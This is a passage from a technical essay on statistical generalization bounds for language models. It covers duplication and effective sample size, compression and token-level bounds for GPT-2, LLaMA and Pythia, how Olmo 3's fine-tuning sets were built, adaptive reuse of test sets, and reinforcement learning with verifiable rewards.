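Uneven repetition can leave the sample worth less than its number of distinct documents. If document i appears rᵢ times, its loss counts rᵢ times in the average, and Hoeffding's inequality then holds with m replaced by

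m_eff = (Σ rᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ²

If the topic above has a million documents in each tier, all drawn independently, the mix contains 18 million copies of 12 million distinct documents, because eleven tiers appear once and one appears seven times. The effective number of documents is 18² / (11 + 49), or 5.4 million. Using 18 million in the bound would make the penalty too small by a factor of 1.8.

Texts can also share an origin without being copies. For midtraining, the Olmo developers generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, which gave 750,000 different problems. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) handles a similar structure in a bound for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The proof draws N tasks independently and then M sequences from each, and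 treats N and M as separate quantities. A bound for the derived math problems would likewise need to separate the number of original problems from the number generated from each.

Sampling at random from the finished mix avoids all these problems, but the resulting guarantee would be just as strong if the mix were a few thousand documents copied many times.

### Weights fitted to the data

The usual theory assumes that the distribution is fixed before the sample is drawn. Olmo's developers partly reversed this order. They collected documents, trained small models on such data and used the results to set each source's weight in the mixture. If the same documents then serve as the sample, they are not draws from a distribution that was fixed beforehand. The developers may have given a source more weight because the documents they collected from it happened to be unusually helpful, and other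 documents of that kind might be less so.

One remedy is to freeze the pool and the weights before drawing the sample. Another, which keeps the original documents as the sample, is to extend the union bound to every possible mixture by counting the bits that specify the weights, as with other settings tuned on the sample. The largest Olmix experiment has 64 sources. With weights rounded to ten bits each, that many sources would add 640 bits to the 500,000 bits of the example's model file. The penalty would rise only from 0.1472 to 0.1473, provided that the effective number of documents stays about the same.

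The developers chose weights that lowered the loss on benchmark answers. This undermines the benchmarks more than the bound, because good scores on those benchmarks are no longer independent evidence. Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept four benchmarks out of development and used them only at the end. They also deleted the passages they found in the midtraining data that matched benchmark questions. Benchmark questions should then have almost no probability under the midtraining distribution, so a benchmark score can't estimate the risk under it.

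No way of drawing from the pool can reduce the selection error in Meng's identity, which comes from how the developers built the pool.

### Published and secret recipes

The Olmo release includes the data pools, the mixes and the code, so outsiders can write down the pretraining distribution and sample from it. However, the published mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. Most other downloadable models are only open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters but not the training data, and developers of closed models publish neither.

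The developers of these models could still state the distributions that their samplers followed and compute a bound. Outsiders can't, because they don't know which documents had a positive probability or how those documents were weighted. If they have the model's parameters, they can measure its loss on a public corpus, but the result applies only to that corpus. For a bound under the model's training distribution, they have to rely on figures from the developer that they can't check.

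## Over which distribution do the published pretraining bounds hold?

The first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models use losses measured on three public corpora, OpenWebText, Amber and the Pile, so secret training recipes were not an obstacle. Each bound involves a random draw, an average loss that the analyst can compute, and an average loss on new data that the theorem limits. The papers define all three differently, so their bounds hold over different distributions.

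### Documents as data points

Lotfi and colleagues' bounds (ICML 2024) treat each document as one data point. They trained models with the GPT-2 Small architecture (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens. A document's loss is the average over its tokens, so a short page counts as much as a long one. The compression bound requires a loss with a limited range and a model with a short description, and an ordinary language model meets neither requirement.

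Prediction smoothing, the blending with uniform guessing described earlier, limits the range. If p_θ is the model's original prediction for the next token, V the size of the vocabulary and α the share of guessing, the smoothed prediction is

p_h(x) = (1 − α) · p_θ(x) + α/V

No token gets a probability below α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α), and its range is Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α). A larger α narrows the range but raises the loss on confident predictions. With 50,000 tokens, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 narrows the range from 18.8 to 15.6 bits. This would cut about half a bit from the 2.8-bit penalty in the earlier example, but it would increase the loss by as much as 0.85 bits on tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of α after training and counted the choice as part of the model's description.

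SubLoRA shortens the description by restricting how training can change the model. Training starts from random parameters that anyone can reproduce from a seed. Only certain matrices may change, and each change must be the product of two thin matrices, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a matrix of 768 by 768 entries, a change of rank 4 takes 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. A fixed random projection computes all of these numbers from a shorter list of trainable numbers, between 5,000 and 200,000 for the whole model. Near the end of training, the program rounds each number in the list to one of 11 or 17 allowed values and stores the list with a code that uses fewer bits for common values. A list of 50,000 numbers with 11 allowed values takes at most 173,000 bits, whereas 124 million parameters at 16 bits each would take about 2 billion.

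The best model had a certified loss of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. A loss of 12.12 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 4,500 equally likely tokens instead of about 50,000. The certified error rate was 96.4 percent for the model's top prediction and 58.3 percent for its top 100 predictions. Larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. The same architecture trained without SubLoRA had a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits.

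Compression made the model much worse. On held-out text, the SubLoRA model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The certificate therefore applies to a model too poor for practical use.

Lotfi and colleagues treat whole documents as draws from the process that produced the corpus. But in a note on the i.i.d. assumption, they write that they sample the documents independently from the dataset, which would make OpenWebText itself the population.

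Suppose the analyst draws documents from OpenWebText with replacement, and makes as many draws as there are documents, m. The chance that every draw misses a given document is

(1 − 1/m)^m ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

The draws therefore reach about 63 percent of the corpus, so most of the documents in the certified average are already in the sample. The guarantee for the remaining 37 percent is weaker than the penalty suggests, because if a model does worse on these documents than on the others, only 37 percent of the difference shows up in the corpus average. A penalty of one bit thus allows a difference of about 2.7 bits.

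Anyone who holds the corpus can also estimate a model's average loss on it without a complexity penalty. Lotfi and colleagues measure the finished model's loss on only 10,000 randomly chosen documents, because evaluating all of them would take too long. If the analyst picks these documents from the whole corpus after training, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95 percent confidence that the corpus average is at most 0.23 bits above the measured loss, given that the loss has a range of 18.8 bits. This also holds for an uncompressed model. The complexity penalty is needed only for claims about documents outside OpenWebText.

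The size of the bound does not indicate which population it applies to. Lotfi and colleagues explicitly restrict their claim about 1,024-token chunks to OpenWebText, and their best bound for those chunks was 12.09 bits, almost the same as for documents.

### Tokens as data points

A corpus contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counted tokens could allow a much longer model file. But tokens in a document depend on each other, and Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Azuma's inequality, which applies to martingales. The standard example of a martingale is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Each bet may depend on all the earlier results, but its expected gain is always zero. If the bets are also bounded, the average gain over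 many of them is unlikely to be far from zero.

For a language model, the "gain" at each token is the expected loss given the preceding text minus the actual loss. Whatever the preceding text was, this difference has an expected value of zero. Let cᵢ be the context of token i, meaning everything that comes before it. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sequence x₁, …, xₘ, every model h in a discrete class satisfies

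(1/m) Σ E[ −log₂ p_h(Xᵢ | cᵢ) | cᵢ ] ≤ −(1/m) Σ log₂ p_h(xᵢ | cᵢ) + Δ̂ · √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2m) )

On the right, xᵢ is the token that followed cᵢ in the sample, so the first term is the empirical loss. On the left, Xᵢ is a fresh token drawn from the data-generating process's distribution over next tokens given cᵢ. As before, the prior P must not depend on the sample. The smoothing may differ from token to token, so each position has its own range Δᵢ, and Δ̂ is the root mean square of the Δᵢ.

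The left-hand side keeps the contexts fixed and redraws only the next tokens. Suppose every document in a corpus starts with context A, after which the next token is "heads" or "tails" with equal probability. A model that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, both on the corpus and on fresh tokens after A. Now suppose the model gives the true next token a probability of only 1/1024 after another context, B, which is a loss of 10 bits. If half of future documents start with B and the rest with A, the average loss on them will be 5.5 bits. A certificate of little more than one bit would still be correct, because B never occurred in the corpus.

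The theorem limits memorisation. Suppose a corpus contains a million different contexts, each followed by a coin flip, and a model stores every outcome and gives it a probability of 1023/1024. The model's loss on the corpus is almost zero. If the coins were flipped again, about half the outcomes would change and each change would add ten bits of loss, so the expected loss is 5 bits per flip. Storing a million flips takes a million bits, and with a loss range of ten bits the penalty is 5.9 bits, which is more than the expected loss on fresh flips. A low bound would require a much shorter file, which could not hold all the outcomes.

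Drawing fresh tokens requires a probability distribution that exists in the world beyond the stored corpus. Almost every long context occurs only once, so the corpus contains only one next token for it. Redrawing from the corpus would return the same token, and the left-hand side of the bound would equal the empirical loss. The bound is informative only if a different token could have come next, with a definite probability.

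Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is usually the case, since many words have synonyms and a new sentence can begin in many ways. They gave contexts from Amber to LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and found that its predictions were often spread over many tokens. But this experiment measures one model's uncertainty, and a better model might be more certain about the same contexts. Nobody knows how much uncertainty would remain.

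They also considered a version that avoids the assumption. An analyst could turn the corpus into pairs of a context and its next token, train on a random subset of the pairs, and bound the average over all of them. They rejected this version because developers train on continuous text, and because the guarantee would cover only pairs already in the corpus.

The token-level bound allows documents to depend on each other. If the whole web is a single draw, the document-level bound has a sample of size one, but Azuma's inequality still applies to every token. Each token's context must then include all earlier documents. If one page copies another, a fresh draw of its tokens given the earlier page would almost certainly produce the same text. Copies therefore increase the token count m without making the bound cover any new text. Lotfi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that documents are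 independent and preventing the model from using earlier ones as context.

Some applications reuse contexts from training. Biologists who design antibodies often start from known amino acid sequences and change individual positions, so a guarantee for those contexts is useful to them. A model with 94 million parameters, trained on antibody sequences, had a certified loss of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

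For ordinary text, Lotfi and colleagues estimated the left-hand side for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the fresh tokens. The estimates had a 97.9 percent correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence that the certified quantity predicts performance in new contexts, because they had published results for only four models, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy across them.

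In another experiment, the certified performance depended little on distant text. The bound for compressed GPT-2 models was 13.9 bits with no context, 7.9 with the previous four tokens and 7.6 with 1,024. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the last few words, where spelling, grammar and common phrases matter most.

### LLaMA on the Amber corpus

With tokens as data points, Lotfi and colleagues could certify models that write good text. They used published versions of Meta's LLaMA models that had been quantised, or rounded, so that each parameter takes only 2, 3 or 4 bits. They measured the models' losses on a sample of Amber's 1.2 trillion tokens, then computed the bound from those losses and the models' file sizes. The table shows their results for the 2-bit LLaMA2 models and the penalty for an error rate, calculated from the number of parameters.

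| Parameters | Loss bound, base (bits) | Loss bound, chat (bits) | Top-1 error bound, base | Top-1 error bound, chat | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.28 | 4.54 | 47.6% | 49.1% | 0.06 |
| 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.77 | 47.9% | 49.8% | 0.09 |
| 70 billion | 6.14 | 6.40 | 56.2% | 58.3% | 0.20 |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 14.97 | 99.99% | 99.99% | – |

The paper's shorter summary table lists 6.39 bits for the 70-billion-parameter base model. That figure is probably the chat model's, since the error rates beside it match the chat model's.

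The largest model has 70 billion parameters at 2 bits each, which make a file of 140 billion bits. Multiplying by ln 2 gives 97 billion, dividing by twice 1.2 trillion gives 0.040, and the square root gives a penalty of 0.20. The certified error rate is therefore at least 20 percentage points above the measured one. For the next-token loss, the penalty is 0.20 times the range of the loss. When the model's predictions are mixed with one tenth uniform guessing over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, the penalty is about 3.6 bits, more than half of the certified 6.14.

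If the data points were documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, the same calculation for Amber would give a penalty of 6.4 times the range, too large for the bound to be informative. Even with tokens as data points, the bounds get looser as the models grow. Larger models predict Amber better, but their files are also larger, which increases the penalty because the corpus stays the same size.

Lotfi and colleagues state that they don't know what data Meta trained these models on. Amber contains Wikipedia articles, computer code, scientific papers and filtered web crawls, so it likely overlaps with that data.

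The bound holds in either case because the union bound covers every possible model file, whatever text Meta used to produce it. The bound applies to fresh next tokens after Amber's contexts, not to Meta's training mixture.

Overlap does determine whether the complexity penalty is necessary. If no text from Amber had influenced the models, Amber would be an ordinary test set, and 10,000 random tokens would give a penalty of 1.2 percentage points instead of 20, as with the held-out documents in the earlier example. The rest of the penalty is needed because we don't know which text had influenced the models.

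The chat versions, which Meta fine-tuned for dialogue, have looser bounds than the base models at every model size and quantisation level. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning harmed generalization in next-token prediction. A chat model has as many parameters as its base model, so the penalty is about the same, and the difference must come mainly from a higher loss on Amber. The chat models therefore predict this corpus less well, but the result doesn't show that they overfit more. They may well predict conversations better, which a bound over Amber doesn't measure.

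### A bound that uses the variance

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss and ignores how much the losses vary within it. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi and colleagues bound the same quantity as the Azuma version but use a Freedman-style inequality, which accounts for this variation. They measure losses in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

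Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits per parameter after quantisation. The file length per token, in nats, is then κ = (N/D) · b · ln 2, plus a negligible term for the failure probability. For a smoothed and quantised model,

risk ≤ empirical loss + κ · log V + Σ · √κ + √(2κ) + quantisation gap

Here the empirical loss is that of the original model, and the quantisation gap is how much rounding the parameters raises it. Σ measures how far the losses on individual tokens scatter around the loss the model would expect if its own predictions were correct. Finzi and colleagues use this value because nobody can compute the true expected loss at each token. The term √(2κ) is the amount that smoothing adds to the bound.

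This bound improves on Azuma's inequality because the range of the loss now multiplies κ rather than √κ, and κ is well below 1. Finzi and colleagues give an example with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The four terms added to the empirical loss are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. The token-level Azuma penalty for the same file would be about 3 nats, before adding any terms for smoothing or quantisation. The empirical loss here is around 2 nats, and the bound would become vacuous at about 11.

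To explain why larger models generalize better, Finzi and colleagues kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. With this ratio and a fixed number of bits, κ stays constant as models grow. But they found that Σ and the quantisation gap both shrink, so the bound on the gap between risk and empirical loss shrinks too.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers published the training data, the Pile, and intermediate versions of each model. For each size, they chose a version trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter and quantised it to 4 bits. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model, which didn't quantise properly, and had to interpolate the results for the two smallest. For the other models, Σ fell roughly as 0.27 + 8337 · N^(−0.54), which is about 0.4 for a billion parameters.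 The terms that don't improve with size are much larger. With 4 bits and a vocabulary of 50,000, κ · log V is 1.5 nats and √(2κ) is 0.53.

The corpus in Finzi and colleagues' bound is also the one the models trained on, which may not be true of the bounds for LLaMA and Amber. But the bound applies to smoothed, quantised versions of models from partway through training. The theorem again assumes a probability distribution for the next token and covers only the contexts in the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from single tokens in these contexts to complete texts is still poorly understood, and suggest that the quality of a model's generated text may be more relevant than its loss on natural text.

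Finzi and colleagues also looked for evidence that κ shrinks with scale. They used prequential coding, in which a sender transmits the training data batch by batch while the receiver trains an identical copy of the model. Sending each batch takes as many bits as the current model's loss on it. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the final model gives an estimate of the information in the model. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of N, much more slowly than the file size. It gave worse bounds than quantisation for the Pythia models, but the trends suggest that it would give better ones above 20 billion parameters.

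### Bounds from 2026

The subtraction in the prequential estimate is a heuristic because it doesn't produce a file from which anyone could reconstruct the model. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a code that does. A teacher model trains on real text. A student model generates candidate batches of text from its own predictions, the teacher selects one by a random rule, and the student trains on it. The rule makes the selected batch equivalent to a random sample from the teacher. The file records only which candidate the teacher selected at each step, and a receiver with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates and repeat the student's training. When the two models nearly agree, the teacher usually selects an early candidate, so the record is short.

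For models with about 20 tokens per parameter, Qiu and colleagues report a code length of about 1 bit per parameter. In the 2025 formula, reducing the code length from 4 bits per parameter to 1 would lower the sum of κ · log V and √(2κ) from 2.0 nats to 0.64. They report the tightest bounds so far for models with a billion parameters, tighter even than those from an ideal 4-bit quantisation that causes no error. They calculate the length of the code without producing it, because finding the selected candidates can be prohibitively slow.

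The student trains only on model-generated text, but the bound can still apply to web text. The bound holds over the distribution that produced the text on which the analyst measures the loss, as with LLaMA and Amber. A shorter code reduces the penalty but doesn't make that distribution any better defined.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a different distribution. It gives guarantees for a judge, a model that assesses another model's outputs, over the outputs of a fixed generator. Given a prompt, the generator assigns an exact probability to every output, so this part of the distribution requires no assumption about how people write. A distribution must still be specified for the prompts.

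Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, specify the form of the entire data-generating law. In their model, each document has a randomly drawn "context function" that represents its topic. The probability of each next token is proportional to the exponential of a score with two parts. One part depends on the last few tokens in the same way in every document, like grammar, and the other depends on the document's context function. The documents are independent by definition, and new ones follow the same law as the training documents. For this law, Kong and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of transformers. The bound covers new contexts as well as old ones, but only for the last token of each document.

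This distribution is well defined and independent of any stored corpus, but Kong and colleagues say it is not intended for generating text. Their proof requires the scores to stay within fixed limits, but in real text a few tokens are usually far more probable than the rest. If the scores had to lie between −3 and 3, for example, no token could be more than about 400 times as probable as another. With a vocabulary of 50,000, even the most probable next token would then have a probability below 1 percent.

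## Does a curated fine-tuning set have a distribution?

A pretraining corpus consists mostly of text that people wrote for their own purposes. For fine-tuning, developers decide what the model should do and then write, generate or select examples of it. In an instruction set, each prompt comes with a good response for the model to imitate. In a preference set, each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other. (Some developers also train reward models on preference sets, to grade responses in reinforcement learning.)

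### How the Olmo developers built their sets

Ettinger and colleagues turned the Olmo 3 base models into two kinds of assistant. Think models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. The table lists the sets they used, and for the Think instruction set it shows the 7B version.

| Set | Examples | Some of the largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Think, instruction | 2,268,468 | Mathematics problems (752,997), Python problems (466,677) |
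| Think, preference | 200,000 | User conversations with chatbots (40,701) |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | Mathematics (30,186), prompts with checkable constraints (30,186) |
| Instruct, instruction | 2,152,112 | Verifiable reasoning problems (310,572), user conversations (302,406), tool use (227,579) |
| Instruct, preference | 259,922 | Prompts with precise instructions (35,057), user conversations (30,248) |
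| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | Mathematics (64,000), general chat (49,950) |

Many prompts came from existing public collections, but other language models wrote nearly all the responses in the Think instruction set. In the Think preference set, each prompt has a response from Qwen 3 32B, labeled better, and one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, labeled worse. The labels are based on which model wrote each response, not on a comparison of the two responses.

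The developers then removed examples with unfinished reasoning, code that failed its tests, and requests the model cannot fulfil, such as drawing a picture. They also limited role-play by capping each fictional character at ten appearances, since one had appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts. This probably made the set more useful for training, but it also made it less representative of what users had typed.

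The developers used benchmark results to decide much of the rest. For the instruction sets, they added up to 100,000 examples of each category to a base mix of 100,000, trained a model on each combination and compared the scores. For the Instruct preference set, they tried nine hand-designed mixes and kept the one that scored best.

### Written, generated and adversarial prompts

The Think instruction set includes 290 prompts about the model's own identity. If developers write such prompts by hand, the prompts are a finite population rather than a sample from a distribution, because nothing determines how likely the developers were to write other questions instead. A bound therefore has no wider population to cover.

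Choosing prompts deliberately is often the right way to train a model. Suppose a developer's specification has a rule for a situation that arises in one conversation out of 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would miss that situation about 90 percent of the time, whereas someone choosing prompts by working through the specification would include it. The chosen prompts are better for teaching the rule, but they can't be used to estimate how often the model will break it in use.

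Generated prompts can have an exact probability distribution. Suppose a program picks a template at random from a fixed list and passes it to a language model with fixed parameters and sampling settings. The probability of an example is then the probability of its template times the model's probability for each token it generated. About 200,000 of Olmo's tool-use conversations come close to this case, because language models wrote the user requests, assistant messages and tool outputs.

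Filtering model-generated responses changes their distribution, but the new distribution is still exactly defined. For many Python problems, the Olmo developers generated up to 16 responses and kept those that passed tests written by another model. If 12 of 16 responses pass for one problem and 4 of 16 for another, the easier problem gets three times the weight, although nobody chose that ratio.

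Whoever controls the generator can draw fresh examples from it and estimate a model's risk under the generator's distribution without any complexity penalty. The estimate applies to the generator's outputs, not to what people would write. Outsiders may also be unable to reproduce the distribution. A GPT-5 agent with access to Google search generated another 6,600 Olmo conversations, so their distribution also depends on the search results at that time.

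Some developers add prompts because an earlier model failed on them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse this practice for classifiers, models that assign labels. They start from an initial distribution D₀ and a distribution D of all the cases of interest. In round t, developers train a classifier h_t on the current distribution D_t, and annotators find the cases in D that it gets wrong. If E_t is the distribution D restricted to those errors, the next round uses

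D_{t+1} = a weighted mixture of D₀, E₀, E₁, …, E_t

For example, let D₀ equal D and let the first classifier err on 5 percent of cases. If D₁ weights D₀ and the collected errors equally, the cases the classifier gets wrong make up 52.5 percent of D₁, because they fill one half and 5 percent of the other. A first classifier with different weaknesses would have led to a different D₁. Each round's distribution is exactly determined once the earlier models are known, but nobody could have written down the distribution of the finished set in advance. The collected errors can't be used to estimate the first classifier's error rate, because they include only cases it got wrong.

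Shirali and colleagues prove that a majority vote of the classifiers from three rounds can reduce an error rate of ε to the order of ε², if D₀ is close enough to D. In general, further rounds are not guaranteed to improve on that order. Wrong labels make the outcome worse. If 1 percent of labels are wrong and a classifier gives the right answer everywhere, all its apparent errors are mislabelled cases, and they make up just over half of the next distribution. These results assume that annotators find errors perfectly and that D exists. The second assumption is in doubt for prompts.

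Olmo's reinforcement learning prompts also depend on a model, in this case through filtering. Before this stage, the 7B Think model attempted each prompt eight times, and the developers dropped the prompts it solved at least six times. They reused the filtered set for the 32B model, so the smaller model's abilities helped determine the larger model's training distribution.

### How many independent prompts?

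Prompts by one author, or from one template, tend to resemble each other. Suppose a set of 100,000 prompts consists of 50 groups of 2,000, each by a different author, and that a model's losses on two prompts from the same group have a correlation of 0.05. If n is the number of prompts, b the group size, ρ the correlation and σ² the variance of a single loss, the variance of the average loss is

(σ²/n) · (1 + (b − 1) · ρ)

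The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is 1 + 1,999 × 0.05 = 100.95. The set is therefore as informative as 100,000/100.95, or about 990, independent prompts. For a model that errs on 30 percent of prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.14 if all 100,000 prompts were independent.

More prompts from the same authors would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 50/0.05 = 1,000. With 100 authors writing 1,000 prompts each, it would be about 1,960. Both figures assume that the authors are a random sample from some population, which a hired team is not.

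Hoeffding's inequality is stricter than the variance formula. Only the 50 group averages are independent, and applying the inequality to them gives a penalty of 17 percentage points at 95 percent confidence for a model fixed in advance.

In Olmo's Think instruction set, the 752,997 mathematics examples come from a collection that repeats each problem 16 times with different responses, which suggests roughly 47,000 distinct problems. If the losses on two responses to the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, these examples would provide about as much information as 89,000 independent ones.

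### What a random split certifies

Suppose the developer shuffles the 100,000 prompts, trains on half of them, and tests the model on 10,000 of the other 50,000. The penalty is 1.2 percentage points, as for the 10,000 held-out documents in the earlier example, and it applies to the error rate on all 50,000 prompts left out of training. Correlation within groups does not matter here because the prompts are fixed and only the split is random, as in the finite-population theorem.

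The guarantee covers the remaining prompts by the same 50 authors. To get a guarantee for prompts by new authors, the developer has to hold out everything that some of the 50 wrote. With ten authors held out, the penalty in Hoeffding's bound is 39 percentage points, and the bound again assumes that authors are random draws.

Even the guarantee for the same set weakens if developers use the test prompts to choose their training data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that a test result is a valid estimate only if the model is independent of the test set. If a developer compares 1,000 training mixes on 1,000 test questions, and every resulting model has a true accuracy of 50 percent, the best one will score about 55 percent by luck.

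If the developer lists all the mixes in advance, a union bound over the list corrects for this. But each result usually influences which mix the developer tries next. Research on this problem, called adaptive data analysis, began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which studied how to estimate averages. One solution in the 2015 paper is to count the information that leaks from the test set. If k bits describe all the results so far, there are at most 2^k possible next steps. If each step has a failure probability of β, the total failure probability is at most 2^k · β.

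With 10,000 test prompts, the penalty grows from 1.2 points to 2.9 after 20 yes-or-no answers about whether a model passed some threshold, and to 9.7 after 20 exact scores, which take about 13 bits each. This argument makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, so it also works for a random split of a curated set. Dwork and colleagues also offer an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits how much the answers reveal about the test set. It only confirms a training result when the test set agrees with it, and adds noise to the answer when it doesn't. Its guarantee against overfitting is for i.i.d. samples.

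The Olmo developers used benchmark scores to choose data, learning rates and model versions, and also judged candidates by reading their answers to informal test questions. It is hard to count the bits of information in such impressions. As with the base models, a benchmark kept out of development is a better check. The 7B Think model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark used in development, rose from 77.9 after instruction training to 88.2 after reinforcement learning. Its score on IFBench, which the developers treated as unseen, rose from 30.0 to 41.6. The similar gains suggest that repeated use of IFEval does not explain most of the improvement, though neither result covers prompts unlike those in the benchmarks.

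### Synthetic conversations with real beginnings

Generated data often start from real examples, which creates dependence between the two. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) study this in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* for conversations with a goal, such as guessing an object in twenty questions, selling a car or buying a product online. They take the first observation and action of a real conversation and have a language model continue it by playing both sides. Their method, BOOST, weights each real or synthetic conversation in training and learns the weights from a small validation set of real conversations.

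They also prove a bound on the number of steps a model needs to finish a task. With probability at least 1−δ,

expected steps on new tasks ≤ Σ wᵢ · Tᵢ + C · H · √( (KL(Q‖P₀) + log(2/δ)) / n_eff ) + Δ_task

Tᵢ is the expected number of steps on training task i, and wᵢ is that task's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. H is the maximum number of steps, and C is a constant. The term KL(Q‖P₀) measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from a prior centred on the pretrained model, and it plays the part of log 1/P(h) in the compression bound. The effective sample size n_eff is 1/Σ wᵢ², the same quantity as for documents repeated unequally. Finally, Δ_task is the largest difference, for any policy in the class, between its average steps on the target tasks and on the weighted training tasks. (A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.)

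The proof assumes that the tasks are independent, that the weights are fixed, and that the prior does not depend on the fine-tuning data. It uses an inequality from *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011), which extends PAC-Bayesian bounds from i.i.d. data to martingales, as Azuma's inequality does for tokens. The tasks can therefore come from different distributions.

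Synthetic tasks that start from real conversations depend on them. Verma and colleagues therefore place all the real tasks first in the sequence and assume that the synthetic tasks are independent of each other given the real ones. They leave out some technical details of this extension. For the synthetic part, the bound then averages over new continuations of the same real openings, much as the token-level bounds average over new tokens after the same contexts.

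If all conversations have equal weight and the KL term stays the same, adding one synthetic conversation for each real one doubles n_eff and cuts the square-root term by 29 percent. But the synthetic conversations add no new real openings. Any resulting mismatch with the target tasks is counted in Δ_task, which Verma and colleagues do not estimate. They use the bound to explain the trade-off behind their method, not to certify a particular model.

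The theorem also assumes fixed weights, but in practice BOOST computes each weight from the conversation itself. Suppose a model needs 5 steps for half of all tasks and 15 for the rest, so the true average is 10. If the learned weights count each quick task twice as much as each slow one, the weighted average is about 8.3 steps, and more data will not remove the difference. The theorem would cover learned weights only with a further correction, such as a union bound over the possible weightings.

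The experiments are better evidence about new tasks than the bound is. Verma and colleagues divided the tasks by category, such as car brand or product type, and tested the models in simulated environments on categories absent from the main training data. With little data, BOOST did best in all eight comparisons. In online shopping with Llama-3-8B and one of the two training methods, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.24 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.23 when the synthetic conversations were added without learned weights. However, BOOST also trained on the validation conversations, which came from the same categories as the test. Part of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come from that exposure, so the scores are weaker evidence about categories absent from both the main training data and the validation data.

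## Does reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs have a fixed distribution?

A fine-tuning set is complete before training starts, so an analyst can at least sample from it at random. For reinforcement learning, developers store only the prompts. The model generates the responses during training, so their distribution changes with each model update.

### Fixed prompts, changing responses

Let ρ(x) be the probability of prompt x, and let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ answers it with response y. Each rollout then comes from the joint law

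D_θ(x, y) = ρ(x) · π_θ(y|x)

Training changes only the second factor. Suppose ρ gives two arithmetic problems a probability of 1/2 each, and an update raises the model's success rate on the first from 40 to 90 percent. The probability of drawing the first problem together with a correct answer rises from 0.2 to 0.45, although the problem itself is as likely as before.

For any fixed set of parameters, the model defines an exact distribution over responses to each prompt, as it does for model-generated fine-tuning examples. The joint distribution of prompts and responses is therefore as well defined as the prompt distribution ρ.

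A whole training run has no single joint distribution. The parameters at each step depend on the responses the model generated earlier, so two runs with different random seeds go through different sequences of distributions. As with dynamic mixing in pretraining, the distribution at each step is exactly defined given everything before it, but the sequence can't be listed in advance.

A guarantee about the training process therefore differs from one about the final policy. A guarantee about the process might limit how far the rewards earned during training differ from the successive policies' expected rewards. If the success rate rose steadily from 20 to 80 percent, the average would be about 50 percent, but the released model could be much better than that or, after a bad last update, much worse. For a guarantee about the final policy, the analyst freezes the parameters, which fixes D_θ.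 The earlier policies then matter only as part of the procedure that produced θ, and the compression bound doesn't restrict that procedure.

### Moving the randomness out of the model

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compute guarantees of the second kind. With verifiable rewards, a program grades each response, for example by comparing its final answer with the known solution or by running tests on its code. The guarantees are lower bounds because higher rewards are better, unlike losses.

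In pretraining, the model and the document together determine the loss. In reinforcement learning, the same model may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, with probabilities that depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model with a standard technique called Gumbel-max reparameterization. For each token, the sampling program picks

next token = the v with the largest value of ℓ_v / τ + ξ_v

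Here ℓ_v is the model's raw score for token v, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The noise ξ_v is drawn from the Gumbel distribution. A program can compute it as −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The resulting tokens have exactly the same probabilities as in ordinary sampling.

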